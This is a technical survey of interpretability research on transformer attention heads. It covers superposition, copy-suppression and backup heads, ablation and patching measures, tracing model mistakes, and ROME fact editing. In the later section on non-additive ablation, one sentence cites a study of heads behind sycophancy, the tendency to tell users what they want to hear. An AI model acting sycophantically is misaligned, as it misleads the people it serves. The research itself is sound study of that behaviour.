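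Chughtai and colleagues looked for a real example in factual recall, since models probably store many more kinds of fact than they have heads. The scheme requires the active heads to depend on which kind of fact is needed to complete the prompt. In Pythia-2.8b, an open language model, they did not find enough of this dependence. Given "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads look up facts about the Colosseum and promote both "Italy" and "Rome". Others promote countries in general, such as Italy and Spain. The heads that look up facts about the subject do so whichever kind of fact is needed, so one of them still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country.

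"Italy" ranks highest because both kinds of head promote it. Every head here also promotes wrong answers, and only the sum of their outputs is reliable. But an analyst can describe each head's function without mentioning the others, so a group can be more accurate than its members without any superposition.

### Evidence from language models

Language models often have several heads that seem to do the same job, such as induction heads. Chughtai and colleagues ask whether an analyst should treat such a set as one superposed head. In at least one case, the apparent duplicates differed. Kissane and colleagues compared two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, L5H1 and L5H5, on random text with repeated passages. When only one token before the predicted token matched an earlier passage, L5H1 put less than 0.3 of its attention on the token that induction would predict. With longer matches,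 it put over 0.7 there. L5H5 put 0.7 there even with a single matching token.

They then took real text with long matches and changed a token so that only one token still matched. L5H1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's remained at 0.43. The two heads specialise in different kinds of induction, and merging them would hide this difference.

The best evidence for superposition in a language model is statistical. Jermyn and colleagues fitted 100,000 learned features to an attention layer of an 18-layer transformer, letting each feature combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Some loss was inevitable, because the restricted method is a special case of the flexible one. But the restricted features were also harder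 to interpret and attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers called these results a moderate update towards the superposition hypothesis.

As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example from a real language model. They would accept a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when viewed across a few heads. A group of heads that track line breaks together does not qualify, because each head makes sense by itself. Other researchers have built tools on the assumption that the phenomenon exists. For example, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with a larger set of simple learned heads, meant to separate superposed operations.

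### Sharpening a single head

An experiment in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) tests whether correcting an apparent fault in one head helps the model. The model is a small transformer with two attention layers, eight heads in each, and no MLP blocks. Each sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that the model must label. In training, one of the first two images always shows the same character as the third. The dataset has 12,800 characters, and each keeps the same label throughout.

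The model could find the matching image and copy the label beside it, or it could memorise the labels. By the end of training it combined the two. It had memorised which label belonged to a character, but relied on finding that label in the sequence and copying it. When the right label appeared beside an unrelated image, the model still ranked it above the other label 98.7 per cent of the time.

All eight heads in the second layer do this copying, and their average behaviour is similar. They attend from the third image to the correct label, but their average attention to it levels off at around 0.8. If each head's function is to attend to the correct label, all eight perform it imperfectly.

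To test whether the shortfall was a fault, Singh and colleagues changed a head's temperature, a number $T$ that divides its attention scores before the softmax. Lowering $T$ sharpens the head's attention. If a head splits its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two labels, halving $T$ changes the split to about 0.94 to 0.06. They let the head attend only to labels. Sharpening it improved performance when it was the only active head in its layer, but when all eight were active, sharpening one often made performance worse.

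An invented example with two heads shows how this can happen. On some sequence, the first head puts 0.9 of its attention on the right label and 0.1 on the wrong one, while the second puts 0.4 on the right label and 0.6 on the wrong one. If both copy in proportion to their attention, the right label leads by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Sharpening the second head until it attends only to the wrong label changes the total to 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the model gets the answer wrong. Sharpening would help on sequences where this head already attends more to the right label. Its divided attention had been useful because it kept the head's influence small when the head did not clearly distinguish the right label from the wrong one.

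Singh and colleagues found that heads with the same average pattern behave differently on individual sequences. They suggest that the heads hold the 12,800 associations in superposition, since each head has only eight dimensions, but they call their evidence preliminary. The invented case requires only several imperfect copies of one operation that err on different sequences, not superposition. The temperature test is therefore better evidence that the heads depend on one another than that they are in superposition.

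Because of that dependence, the missing 0.2 may not be an error. Full attention to the right label is a sensible standard for a head working alone, but in the full model, moving one head closer to this standard can produce more wrong answers. The shortfall alone therefore does not justify a correction. Adjusting all eight heads together might still improve the group, since the researchers only sharpened heads one at a time.

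### Heads that push against the right answer

The copying heads in that model favour the right label on average, but L10H7, the copy suppression head in GPT-2 Small, consistently makes the right answer less likely on indirect object identification, the task about John and Mary. Three name mover heads copy "John" to the output, while L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, lower its logit, though not by enough to change the model's top answer.

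The model may have learned a circuit for the task and then an anti-circuit that works against it. Chughtai and colleagues raise the possibility that the name movers and the negative heads instead form a single coherent unit.

McDougall and colleagues provide evidence against a special anti-circuit for names. Of all the heads in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 most strongly suppressed both the copied name and the expected continuation of repeated random tokens. Its weights implement the same rule across most of the vocabulary. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, when the model predicts a token, the head's strongest match is an earlier copy of that token. In 84.7 per cent of cases, a token the head attends to is among the ten whose logits it lowers most.

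Such a rule can help the model even if it usually lowers the probability of the right answer. Suppose that copying heads give a repeated word a lead of 4 logits over its only rival, or a probability of 98 per cent, but that the repeated word is right only 88 per cent of the time. A head that cuts the lead by 2 logits brings the probability down to 88 per cent. This lowers the probability of the right answer in 88 of every 100 cases, but it reduces the average loss from about 0.50 to 0.37.

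This arithmetic matches measurements of L10H7, which, like the other negative heads, makes GPT-2 Small less overconfident, while most heads make it more so. McDougall and colleagues warn that this effect may not be the reason negative heads form. Another of their theories is that negative heads form to correct early heads, which learn to copy words naively because a word that has appeared once is likely to appear again. A third is that negative heads counter a side effect of using the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, but this would not explain why such heads also appear in models that use two matrices.

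Treating the heads as a group gives the better account of whether L10H7 is making a mistake. If one judges the copying and the suppression together, lowering "John" is a drawback of a behaviour that helps overall on ordinary text. But the group has no fixed membership, because L10H7 responds to any earlier component that predicts a repeated word, which may be a name mover in one passage and an induction head in the next. One can describe L10H7's function as that of a single head, and needs the other heads only to judge whether it is making a mistake.

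### Self-repair

Negative heads also distort measurements of other heads. If an analyst ablates the name movers, "John" is no longer a strong prediction, so L10H7 stops suppressing it, which partly offsets the effect of the ablation. McGrath and colleagues (2023) had found this kind of self-repair in other language models and called it the hydra effect.

To measure the repair in GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and recorded how much each later head contributed to the lead of "John" over "Mary", before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). Head $c$'s share of the repair is

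$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum runs over all the later components. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39 per cent. This is a share of the repair, and it does not show how much of the lost lead the model recovered.

Other heads, called backup heads, contributed to the repair differently. While the name movers are working, backup heads attend less to the name those heads copy. Without the name movers, they attend to it more and copy it themselves. This part of the mechanism is less well understood. McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that stands for the predicted name from the name movers' output, but this had little effect on most backup heads, so something else in that output must be suppressing them.

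Suppose the name movers add 3 to the lead and the negative heads subtract 1 in response. Direct logit attribution attributes 3 to the name movers, but ablating them lowers the lead by only 2, because the negative heads' subtraction disappears too. If the analyst treats all these heads as one component, both methods give 2. Grouping also makes the methods agree for backup heads, which contribute nothing until the name movers are ablated.

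This is a strong practical argument for groups, but it holds only if the analyst has found every head that does the repair. A negative head can itself have a backup. When L10H7 suppresses a prediction, L11H10 has less to suppress, so ablating L10H7 often causes L11H10 to suppress the prediction instead.

### Groups across layers

L10H7 and L11H10 are in different layers, and heads in different layers can form chains as well as back each other up. Suppose that head 1 writes to position $j$ and head 2, in a later layer, attends to $j$ and passes on what it finds. With $W^{1}$ and $W^{2}$ for their OV matrices, the part of head 2's output that comes through head 1 is

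$$\sum_j A^{2}_{ij}\,W^{2}\Big(\sum_k A^{1}_{jk}\,W^{1}x_k\Big) = \sum_k \big(A^{2}A^{1}\big)_{ik}\,\big(W^{2}W^{1}\big)\,x_k .$$

When a head passes on the output of a head in an earlier layer, the result has the same form as the output of a single head, with attention pattern $A^{2}A^{1}$ and OV matrix $W^{2}W^{1}$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and about 23 trillion routes through its attention blocks if each block offers a choice of 12 heads or the direct path past them.

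The definition of a virtual head is precise but covers only one way for heads to work together. The formula treats head 2's attention pattern as fixed, although head 1 may have helped produce it. An induction head's attention pattern, for example, depends on the output of an earlier head.

Singh and colleagues measured the two kinds of influence in their small transformer by removing the first layer's outputs from one input to the second layer's heads at a time. Accuracy fell from 98.7 to 59.3 per cent when they removed the outputs from the values (the content the heads move), and to 57.5 per cent when they removed them from the keys, which help to determine where the heads attend. It fell only to 95.4 per cent when they removed them from the queries. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A virtual head captures the influence through the values but not through the keys.

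The same experiment shows how a change in one layer can be falsely localised to another. Earlier in training, the model had mostly copied the label beside the matching image, and it later switched to the label it remembered. The switch was visible in the second-layer heads, whose attention moved from one label to the other, but the change was in the first-layer heads, which had stopped attending to the preceding image and begun attending to the label's own position. When the researchers gave earlier versions of the model the second layer from the end of training, the model's behaviour was almost unchanged, except at the very start of training, whereas freezing the first layer froze the behaviour.

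Some representations may also span layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of two layers of an 18-layer model. One autoencoder for both layers matched the accuracy of a separate autoencoder for each, with roughly half as many active features.

### Choosing the group

The main difficulty of working with groups is the number of candidates. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2\times10^{43}$, so an analyst cannot test them all. A rule for choosing among them also has to prevent the analyst from adding heads only because they happen to cancel an error.

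*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced the circuit for indirect object identification, uses three criteria to evaluate a proposed circuit $C$ in the whole model $M$. Let $F(S)$ be the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, averaged over prompts, when only the components in $S$ work normally.

- Faithfulness requires $|F(M)-F(C)|$ to be small, so that the circuit performs about as well as the model.
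- Completeness requires $|F(M\setminus K)-F(C\setminus K)|$ to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. The circuit and the model must respond alike when an analyst removes the same parts from both. (Barez and colleagues use the word more loosely, for how much of the behaviour an account recovers.)
- Minimality requires that, for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of the others for which removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a large difference to $F$.

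The circuit for indirect object identification had a lead of 3.10, 13 per cent below the full model's 3.56. That gap alone is weak evidence about whether the list of heads is right. For example, a model might have two heads, P and Q, that can each do a task alone, and a third head, Z, that does nothing.

| Proposed group | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | no | yes |
| P and Q | yes | yes | yes |
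| P, Q and Z | yes | yes | no |

A group containing only P passes the faithfulness test. But removing P leaves the group with no heads, while the full model can still do the task using the backup head Q. Completeness therefore requires the group to include backup heads, which faithfulness can miss. The whole model also satisfies completeness, because it always behaves identically to itself. Minimality excludes idle heads such as Z, but used alone it would accept any single head with an effect of its own.

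Faithfulness has another weakness when a model has negative heads. If one head adds 1 to the lead and another subtracts 1, a circuit can omit both and still match the model's lead exactly. An analyst would then miss a unit-level mistake and the head that compensates for it. McDougall and colleagues note that methods that look only for heads that help the task can similarly miss negative heads. Minimality does not exclude these heads, because it requires only a large difference, in either direction.

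Checking completeness takes a lot of computation, since even a circuit of 20 heads has more than a million subsets. In practice, an analyst can test only some of them, and may overlook a combination that would reveal a backup head missing from the circuit.

All three criteria also depend on $F$, which measures the lead of one name over the other. Chughtai and colleagues observe that this lead reflects how the model selects between the names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next. A head that raises "John" and "Mary" equally is essential to the answer but contributes nothing to $F$, so a circuit can meet all three criteria without including it.

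Another option is to let the group vary with what the heads are writing. Kissane and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one long vector, so that a single feature could draw on several heads. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ in this long vector, and the part $d_{i,k}$ belongs to head $k$. The head's share of the feature is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

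If a feature's parts for three heads have lengths 3, 1 and 0, the heads' shares are 75, 25 and 0 per cent. The feature then defines a group of the first two heads, but the analyst need not treat them as a unit in everything else they do. This is useful when a head contributes to several tasks. In GPT-2 Small, for example, ablating L10H2 damaged both digit copying and web address completion more than ablating any other head in its layer, so L10H2 can belong to a different group for each task.

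The shares are fixed numbers computed from the autoencoder's weights, so they indicate which heads can write a feature but not which ones did on a given prompt. To find which heads wrote it, Kissane and colleagues split the feature's activation into one term per head, much as direct logit attribution splits a logit. Neither calculation shows why the heads attended where they did, and neither can identify a group that spans two layers.

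## Assigning a mistake to a component

After choosing a component, whether a single head or a group, researchers still have to decide how much of a mistake to assign to it. They use several measures, which can disagree about the same head on the same prompt. For the phrase "keep … at bay", one measure implies that the first of the two "keep" heads works against the right answer, another that it helps a little, and a third that it accounts for half of the effect.

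### Four measures

All the measures here start from the margin $m$, which is the logit of the right token minus the logit of a wrong one. When the margin is negative, the model gives the wrong token a higher probability than the right one.

A component's direct contribution, $(u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})\cdot o_c$, is its own term in the margin, as in direct logit attribution. The ablation effect is the margin that the model loses when an uninformative value replaces the component's output:

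$$A_c = m - m_{\setminus c} .$$

The drop in performance when a component is removed measures how much the model depends on that component, including through its effects on later components. If the drop is negative, the model does better without the component.

For patching, write $m(x;\,o_c(x'))$ for the margin on the original input $x$ when component $c$ has the output it had on a second input $x'$. Noising and denoising then give

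$$N_c = m(x) - m(x;\,o_c(x')), \qquad P_c = m(x';\,o_c(x)) - m(x') .$$

Both measure how much of the difference between the model's answers to the two inputs passes through the component. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, recommends zero ablation when no suitable second input exists.

An analyst can also ablate many random sets of components, record the margin $m_S$ for each set $S$, and fit a weight to every component:

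$$m_S \approx b + \sum_{c \notin S} w_c .$$

The weight $w_c$ estimates how much the component adds to the margin when a random selection of the others is missing too.

### The two heads on "at"

When the preposition is "at", the correct token is "bay". Head 1 directly contributes +1.0 to the difference "mind" minus "bay", and head 2 directly contributes −3.0, so the total favors "bay" by 2. The table shows "bay" minus "mind", so its signs are reversed.

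| Measure on "at" | Head 1 | Head 2 | Pair as one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Ablation with zeros | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − (−1) = +3 | 2 − 0 = +2 |
| Ablation with the average over "in" and "at" | 2 − 1 = +1 | 2 − 1 = +1 | 2 − 0 = +2 |
| Noising with the output on "in" | 2 − 0 = +2 | 2 − 0 = +2 | 2 − (−2) = +4 |
| Weight from random ablations with zeros | −1 | +3 | +2 |

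Removing head 2 puts "mind" ahead by 1.0, so the model makes a mistake. An analyst looking for the component whose removal produces the mistake will identify head 2, even though head 2 had been correcting it and head 1 writes the wrong word. This ablation finding is accurate, and so is the finding from direct contribution, which ties the mistake to head 1.

Removing head 1 improves the margin on "at" from 2 to 3, but it makes the model get "in" wrong by 1. On "in", head 1 adds 3 points towards the right answer and head 2 takes 1 away. Treated as one component, the two heads have a margin of 2 on both inputs, so there is no mistake to assign.

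Noising gives each head +2, half of the total, even though head 1 pushes towards "mind" on both inputs. Head 1 pushes by 3 on "in" and by 1 on "at", and patching measures only the difference. Any push towards the wrong token that is equal on both inputs cancels out. An analyst who patched only between these two prompts would miss head 1's unit-level mistake.

### What replaces the component

Replacing head 1's output with zeros gives an ablation effect of −1, and replacing it with its average gives +1, so whether the head seems to hurt or help depends on the replacement. Zeros remove everything the head writes, while the average removes only the part that varies across inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

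A third option, resampling, replaces the head's output with its output on a randomly chosen input. In this example the random input is "at" half the time, which changes nothing, and "in" half the time, which lowers the margin by 2. The expected drop is 1, the same as with the average. The two methods give different results if the analyst measures loss instead of the margin. With "mind" and "bay" as the only candidates, the loss on "at" is 0.13 for the intact pair, 0.31 when the average replaces head 1's output, and 0.41 under resampling.

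Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the input, which is what an importance score should measure. It can also mislead the later layers, either by making them treat the input as a different one or by giving them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing. To keep it small, they search for the constant that does the least harm:

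$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\,o_c \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original. For the "keep" heads, if "in" and "at" are equally common, this constant is the average. In GPT-2 Small it can be very different. On indirect object identification, the effect of optimal ablation for the median head or MLP block was 11.1 per cent of the effect of zeros, 33.0 per cent of that of the average and 17.7 per cent of that of resampling. By this reckoning, nearly nine tenths of what zero ablation measured for a typical component was damage from the zeros themselves.

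Optimal ablation needs a different loss before an analyst can use it to study mistakes. Its usual loss compares the ablated model's output with the original model's, so any departure raises the loss, even when ablation corrects a wrong answer. Li and Janson mention comparing with the right answers instead. But if most of the test prompts share a right answer, the search may find a constant that simply produces that answer.

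The choice of replacement does not always matter much. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, the study of wrong signs in mathematical work, compared zeros with averages as replacements in Qwen-2.5-72B, and no head changed the wrong sign's lead by more than 0.17 logits.

### Why effects do not add up

The effects of the two "keep" heads add up exactly because both heads write straight to the output. This fails as soon as later components respond to several earlier ones at once. Take two heads P and Q that can each produce a margin of 2 alone. Ablating either costs nothing, but ablating both costs 2. Now suppose instead that the model needs both heads. Ablating either costs 2, and ablating both still costs 2, although the single effects sum to 4. A third term accounts for the gap:

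$$A_{12} = A_1 + A_2 + I_{12},$$

with $I_{12} = 2$ in the first case and $-2$ in the second. For larger groups, every subset of two or more components has a term of its own. Ten heads have 1,013 of them. For *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), this was still few enough to test exhaustively: *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports running GPT-2 Small with all 1,024 subsets of ten heads. Head L10H0 scored −0.24 when patched alone, but +1.02 on a measure of what it contributes in pairs.

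Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that even the score of a single component contains such a term. Noising and denoising differ by exactly the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it:

$$N_c - P_c = m(x) - m(x';\,o_c(x)) - m(x;\,o_c(x')) + m(x') .$$

The right-hand side is zero if the component's effect is the same whichever input the rest of the model is processing. In GPT-2 Small, the effect often differs. L9H6, a name mover head that copies the right name, had the second-highest score of 144 heads under denoising (+1.09) but the third-lowest under noising (−0.47). An analyst who ran only the noising test might list L9H6 as a source of error, even though it writes the right answer.

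How much the two tests disagree depends partly on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996) when the two prompts differed only in whether a word was singular or plural. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Medium, with all the names replaced, the correlation was 0.15.

A head's apparent contribution to a mistake can also change sign when other heads are ablated. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured an effect of −1.25 for L10H7, the copy suppression head, in the intact model, and +0.27 after they ablated the name movers. The combined effect of the 118 heads outside the known circuit also changed sign. Ablating them lowered the right name's lead by 1.44 when the circuit was working and raised it by 1.08 when it was not. Describing these heads as helpful or harmful would therefore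 be misleading without saying which other components were active.

Backup heads make this worse, because testing components one at a time in the intact model cannot distinguish an idle component from a perfectly dormant backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves this and proposes ablating a known group first, then looking for components whose own ablation effects grow. In GPT-2 Small, removing the three name movers reduced a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight documented backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

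Within one model, ablating several heads together can have a smaller or larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies heads involved in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ablating the top six heads together had 0.17 to 0.24 times the summed effect of ablating them one by one. For the top ten, the ratio was 0.96 for one form of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 for two others.

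Because components interact, it is also unclear how a pusher and a corrector are related. A corrector in a later layer might take the pusher's output as input and cancel it, or the pusher's effect might reach the model's output only through a later head. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching cannot distinguish these arrangements. Path patching distinguishes them by letting the patched output reach only one chosen later component.

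### Random ablations and COAR

Random ablation is a compromise between testing components one at a time and testing every subset. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced a version called COAR (component attribution via regression) in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They define a component as any node with parameters in the graph of a model's computation, where a node is a function that turns incoming values into an outgoing one. They acknowledge that one model has several valid graphs, whose nodes may be attention blocks, heads or even single parameters. For each input, COAR zeroes the parameters of many random sets of components and fits the weights $w_c$ by least squares.

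The fit assigns some weight to backups that single ablations miss. If an experiment ablates P and Q independently, each with probability $p$, the fitted weight of each head is $2p$. With $p$ at one half, each head gets a weight of 1, and the two weights add up to the full margin of 2. But Shah and colleagues fitted their weights to experiments that ablated only 5 or 10 per cent of components at a time. At those rates P and Q would get weights of 0.1 or 0.2, so a low weight is weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

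Shah and colleagues tested COAR on three image classifiers, which they divided into 2,306 filters, 22,720 filters and 82,944 rows of weight matrices, respectively. (A filter is a small pattern detector that an image model applies across the whole picture.) They fitted COAR's weights for each image to between 50,000 and 200,000 random ablations, then predicted the margin after new ones. The predictions had average correlations of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.76 with the true margins, compared with 0.52, 0.34 and 0.65 for adding up the effects of single ablations. Shah and colleagues note that single ablation resembles activation patching but changes parameters instead of activations. COAR also made useful predictions for two language models, GPT-2 on simple stories and Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions.

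Shah and colleagues then used the weights to correct mistakes. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had misclassified a ballpoint pen as a keyboard. Zeroing three of its 22,720 filters corrected the answer. They could correct every misclassified image in the validation set this way, with a separate edit for each. The median edit lowered accuracy from 75.36 to 75.18 per cent on the validation set and from 86.09 to 85.93 per cent on the training set.

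Although the average changes are small, some individual images changed more. The edit that fixed the ballpoint pen lowered the margin of some other validation images by more than 5 points. Fixing one image is also limited evidence that the chosen filters caused the mistake, since a search through 22,720 filters may find a few that happen to move that image in the right direction. A shared cause is more plausible when an edit works on new inputs. Shah and colleagues edited another image model, CLIP, which misidentified objects that had a written word such as "taxi" placed over them. They chose 300 components using 15 pairs of images with artificial text. Zeroing those components raised accuracy on photographs containing real written words from 54 to 86 per cent.

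### Mistakes traced in language models

Most tests of attribution methods use questions that the model gets right. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has two tracks. One excludes wrong answers, and the paper suggests explaining failures as a possible extension. The other scores a method separately on finding components that help and on finding components with any strong effect, including harmful ones. An analyst tracing a mistake needs a method that can find components of the second kind.

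*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on completing short lines of code with one to four closing parentheses. All the models handled one and two parentheses perfectly, but every GPT-2 model failed on all the prompts that needed four. The paper checked whether the direct contribution of each head and MLP neuron favoured the right number of parentheses over the other three. It called a component's mechanism sound if it was right at least 70 per cent of the time on more than one of the four subtasks.

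Few components met this standard. In CodeLlama-7b, 34 of 1,024 heads reached 70 per cent on at least one subtask, and only seven did so on more than one. One of these, L30H0, was right almost 100 per cent of the time on all four subtasks, while the full model averaged 96 per cent. It attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. Many other components promote several answers at once. For example, neuron 11 in layer 19 promotes both three and four parentheses whenever its activation is positive. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models have sound mechanisms, but that unreliable ones often outweigh them.

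To test this, they left the unreliable heads alone and multiplied the outputs of the most reliable ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Boosting ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on both three and four parentheses from 0 to about 100 per cent. Boosting 20 heads had mixed but mostly small effects on HumanEval, a general coding test. CodeLlama-7b's score fell from 30.48 to 29.87 per cent, while Pythia-6.9b's rose from 10.36 to 10.97 and Llama2-7b's from 11.58 to 17.07.

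The experiment shows that the right answer was available inside the models but too weak to become the output. It gives less evidence about which components were at fault, because a large enough boost to the right answer would outweigh errors from any source. The soundness test can also misjudge heads that work together. Each of the two "keep" heads favours the right noun after one preposition and the wrong noun after the other, so neither would count as sound, even though together they never make a mistake. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their additive picture may miss components that suppress noise.

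Choosing heads by patching instead of direct contribution worked about as well in the larger models but failed in most of the smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, boosting ten reliable heads gave almost perfect accuracy, but also boosting five heads that patching had identified at earlier token positions reduced accuracy to 4 per cent. These five can matter to the task and still be bad targets for a boost, because they prepare information for later heads and don't write the answer. In Pythia-6.9b, either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100 per cent, so a successful correction does not identify a unique location.

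The study of wrong signs is a harder test because it compares direct contribution with ablation on the same mistakes in five larger models. In Phi-4, head L36H33 pushed towards the wrong sign in determinants by 2.89 logits, more than any MLP block did. Ablating it cut the wrong sign's lead by only 0.46 logits, and this effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. In Gemma-3-27B, two heads in layer 60 had direct contributions close to zero, but on 73 mistakes in integration by parts, ablating L60H5 cut the wrong sign's lead by 0.45 logits and ablating L60H4 raised it by 0.51. Both heads act through later MLP blocks, L60H5 as a pusher towards the wrong sign and L60H4 as a corrector. Removing all the pushers cut the lead by 0.80 logits, but removing a corrector along with them cut it by only 0.41.

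No single head in any of the five models accounted for the wrong signs. In Llama-3.3-70B, several late MLP blocks together had a much larger effect than any head the researchers tested. On 21 integration mistakes, the wrong sign led by 14.61 logits on average. The researchers removed the part of a block's output that lies along a direction associated with the minus sign. Removing it from the most influential block cut the lead by 3.46 logits, and removing it from five blocks cut the lead by 7.09. Removing it from random sets of five blocks cut the lead by only 0.29 on average. In Phi-4, removing it from the chosen blocks had no more effect than removing it from random ones.

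Other recent work also distinguishes heads that carry relevant information from heads that change the answer. According to *COMPASS* (2026), many heads contain a signal of whether an attempt at a problem is correct, but only a few of them alter the model's output when intervened on. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examines models that must identify the step where an AI agent's task went wrong. It hypothesises that some heads locate the failing step while others produce the answer. It identifies the heads that produce the answer by their direct contribution to the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the hypothesis is correct, a model could attend to the right step and still name another.

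Ablation can also correct answers without revealing what was wrong. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) scores heads on code completion with SHAP values, a standard way of dividing a prediction among its inputs. Zeroing a few heads with extreme scores, positive or negative, gave a 15-billion-parameter model up to 271 more correct predictions on one task. The study explains this by proposing that several circuits compete to produce the answer and that removing a few heads settles the competition. If so, the removed heads need not have been faulty.

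Mistral-Small's sign errors on determinants may be similarly hard to assign to a faulty component. When the researchers applied their joint removal, it flipped 11 of the 142 wrong signs and 16 of the 122 correct ones. The MLP blocks they had identified write both correct and wrong signs, so the blocks may contribute to errors by performing their normal function in the wrong place.

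## Whole layers and weight matrices as the component

An analyst can take an attention block, an MLP block, a whole layer or a single weight matrix as the component. In Llama-3.3-70B, several late MLP blocks together had more effect on the wrong signs than any head the researchers tested, so a component larger than a head may suit some errors better.

Analysing a coarse unit as a whole hides any cancellation between its parts. An analyst who studies the attention block containing the two "keep" heads sees no errors in the four phrases, but can't tell from this what will happen if an edit damages one of the heads.

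When whole layers are the components, a correction by a later layer stays visible. If a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small adds 2 to the score of "love" and L10H7 subtracts 2, an analyst who works with layers will still count a unit-level mistake in layer 9. Because layers separate earlier computation from later computation, a head and the one that corrects it can easily be in different layers.

A whole layer's function is also hard to describe. Layer 10 of GPT-2 Small contains head L10H7, which suppresses repeated words, and head L10H2, which contributes to digit copying and web addresses. No short description covers both. Many tasks likewise share MLP blocks.

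The term "layer" is ambiguous. Mueller and colleagues count both the output of a full layer and the output of one block inside it as possible units. A full layer's output is the state of the residual stream, which also carries the outputs of earlier layers, so a large effect from the state after layer 15 doesn't show that layer 15's own computation produced the effect.

### Causal tracing

The best-known attempt to locate knowledge in layers is by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They asked where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as the city of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

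1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the state at every layer and token position.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but return one state, at one position and layer, to its clean value. The rest of the computation continues from there.

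With $p$ for the probability of the right answer, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the state $h$ are

$$\mathrm{TE} = p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}, \qquad \mathrm{IE}_h = p_{\text{noised},\,h\text{ restored}} - p_{\text{noised}} .$$

This is denoising, with a noised subject instead of a second prompt. On one prompt about the Space Needle, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the subject reduced this to 0.001. If restoring some state raised the probability to 0.4, it would recover 43 per cent of the lost probability.

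Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state after layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the outputs of particular blocks at that token, MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention blocks up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

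They then checked whether the early states had their effect through the MLP blocks. They restored a state as before but kept that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. There was no such difference when they held the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead.

From this they proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store a given fact equally well. If so, tracing can show which block holds a fact without showing that the fact had to be stored there.

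### Editing one matrix

Meng and colleagues tested the hypothesis by editing the second weight matrix of a single MLP block to change facts the model recalls. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats this matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value $v = Wk$ for each key $k$, where $k$ is the vector of the block's neuron activations.

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first finds the subject's key $k_*$. It averages the neuron activations at the subject's last token over texts in which different random words precede the subject. Next, it searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

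$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

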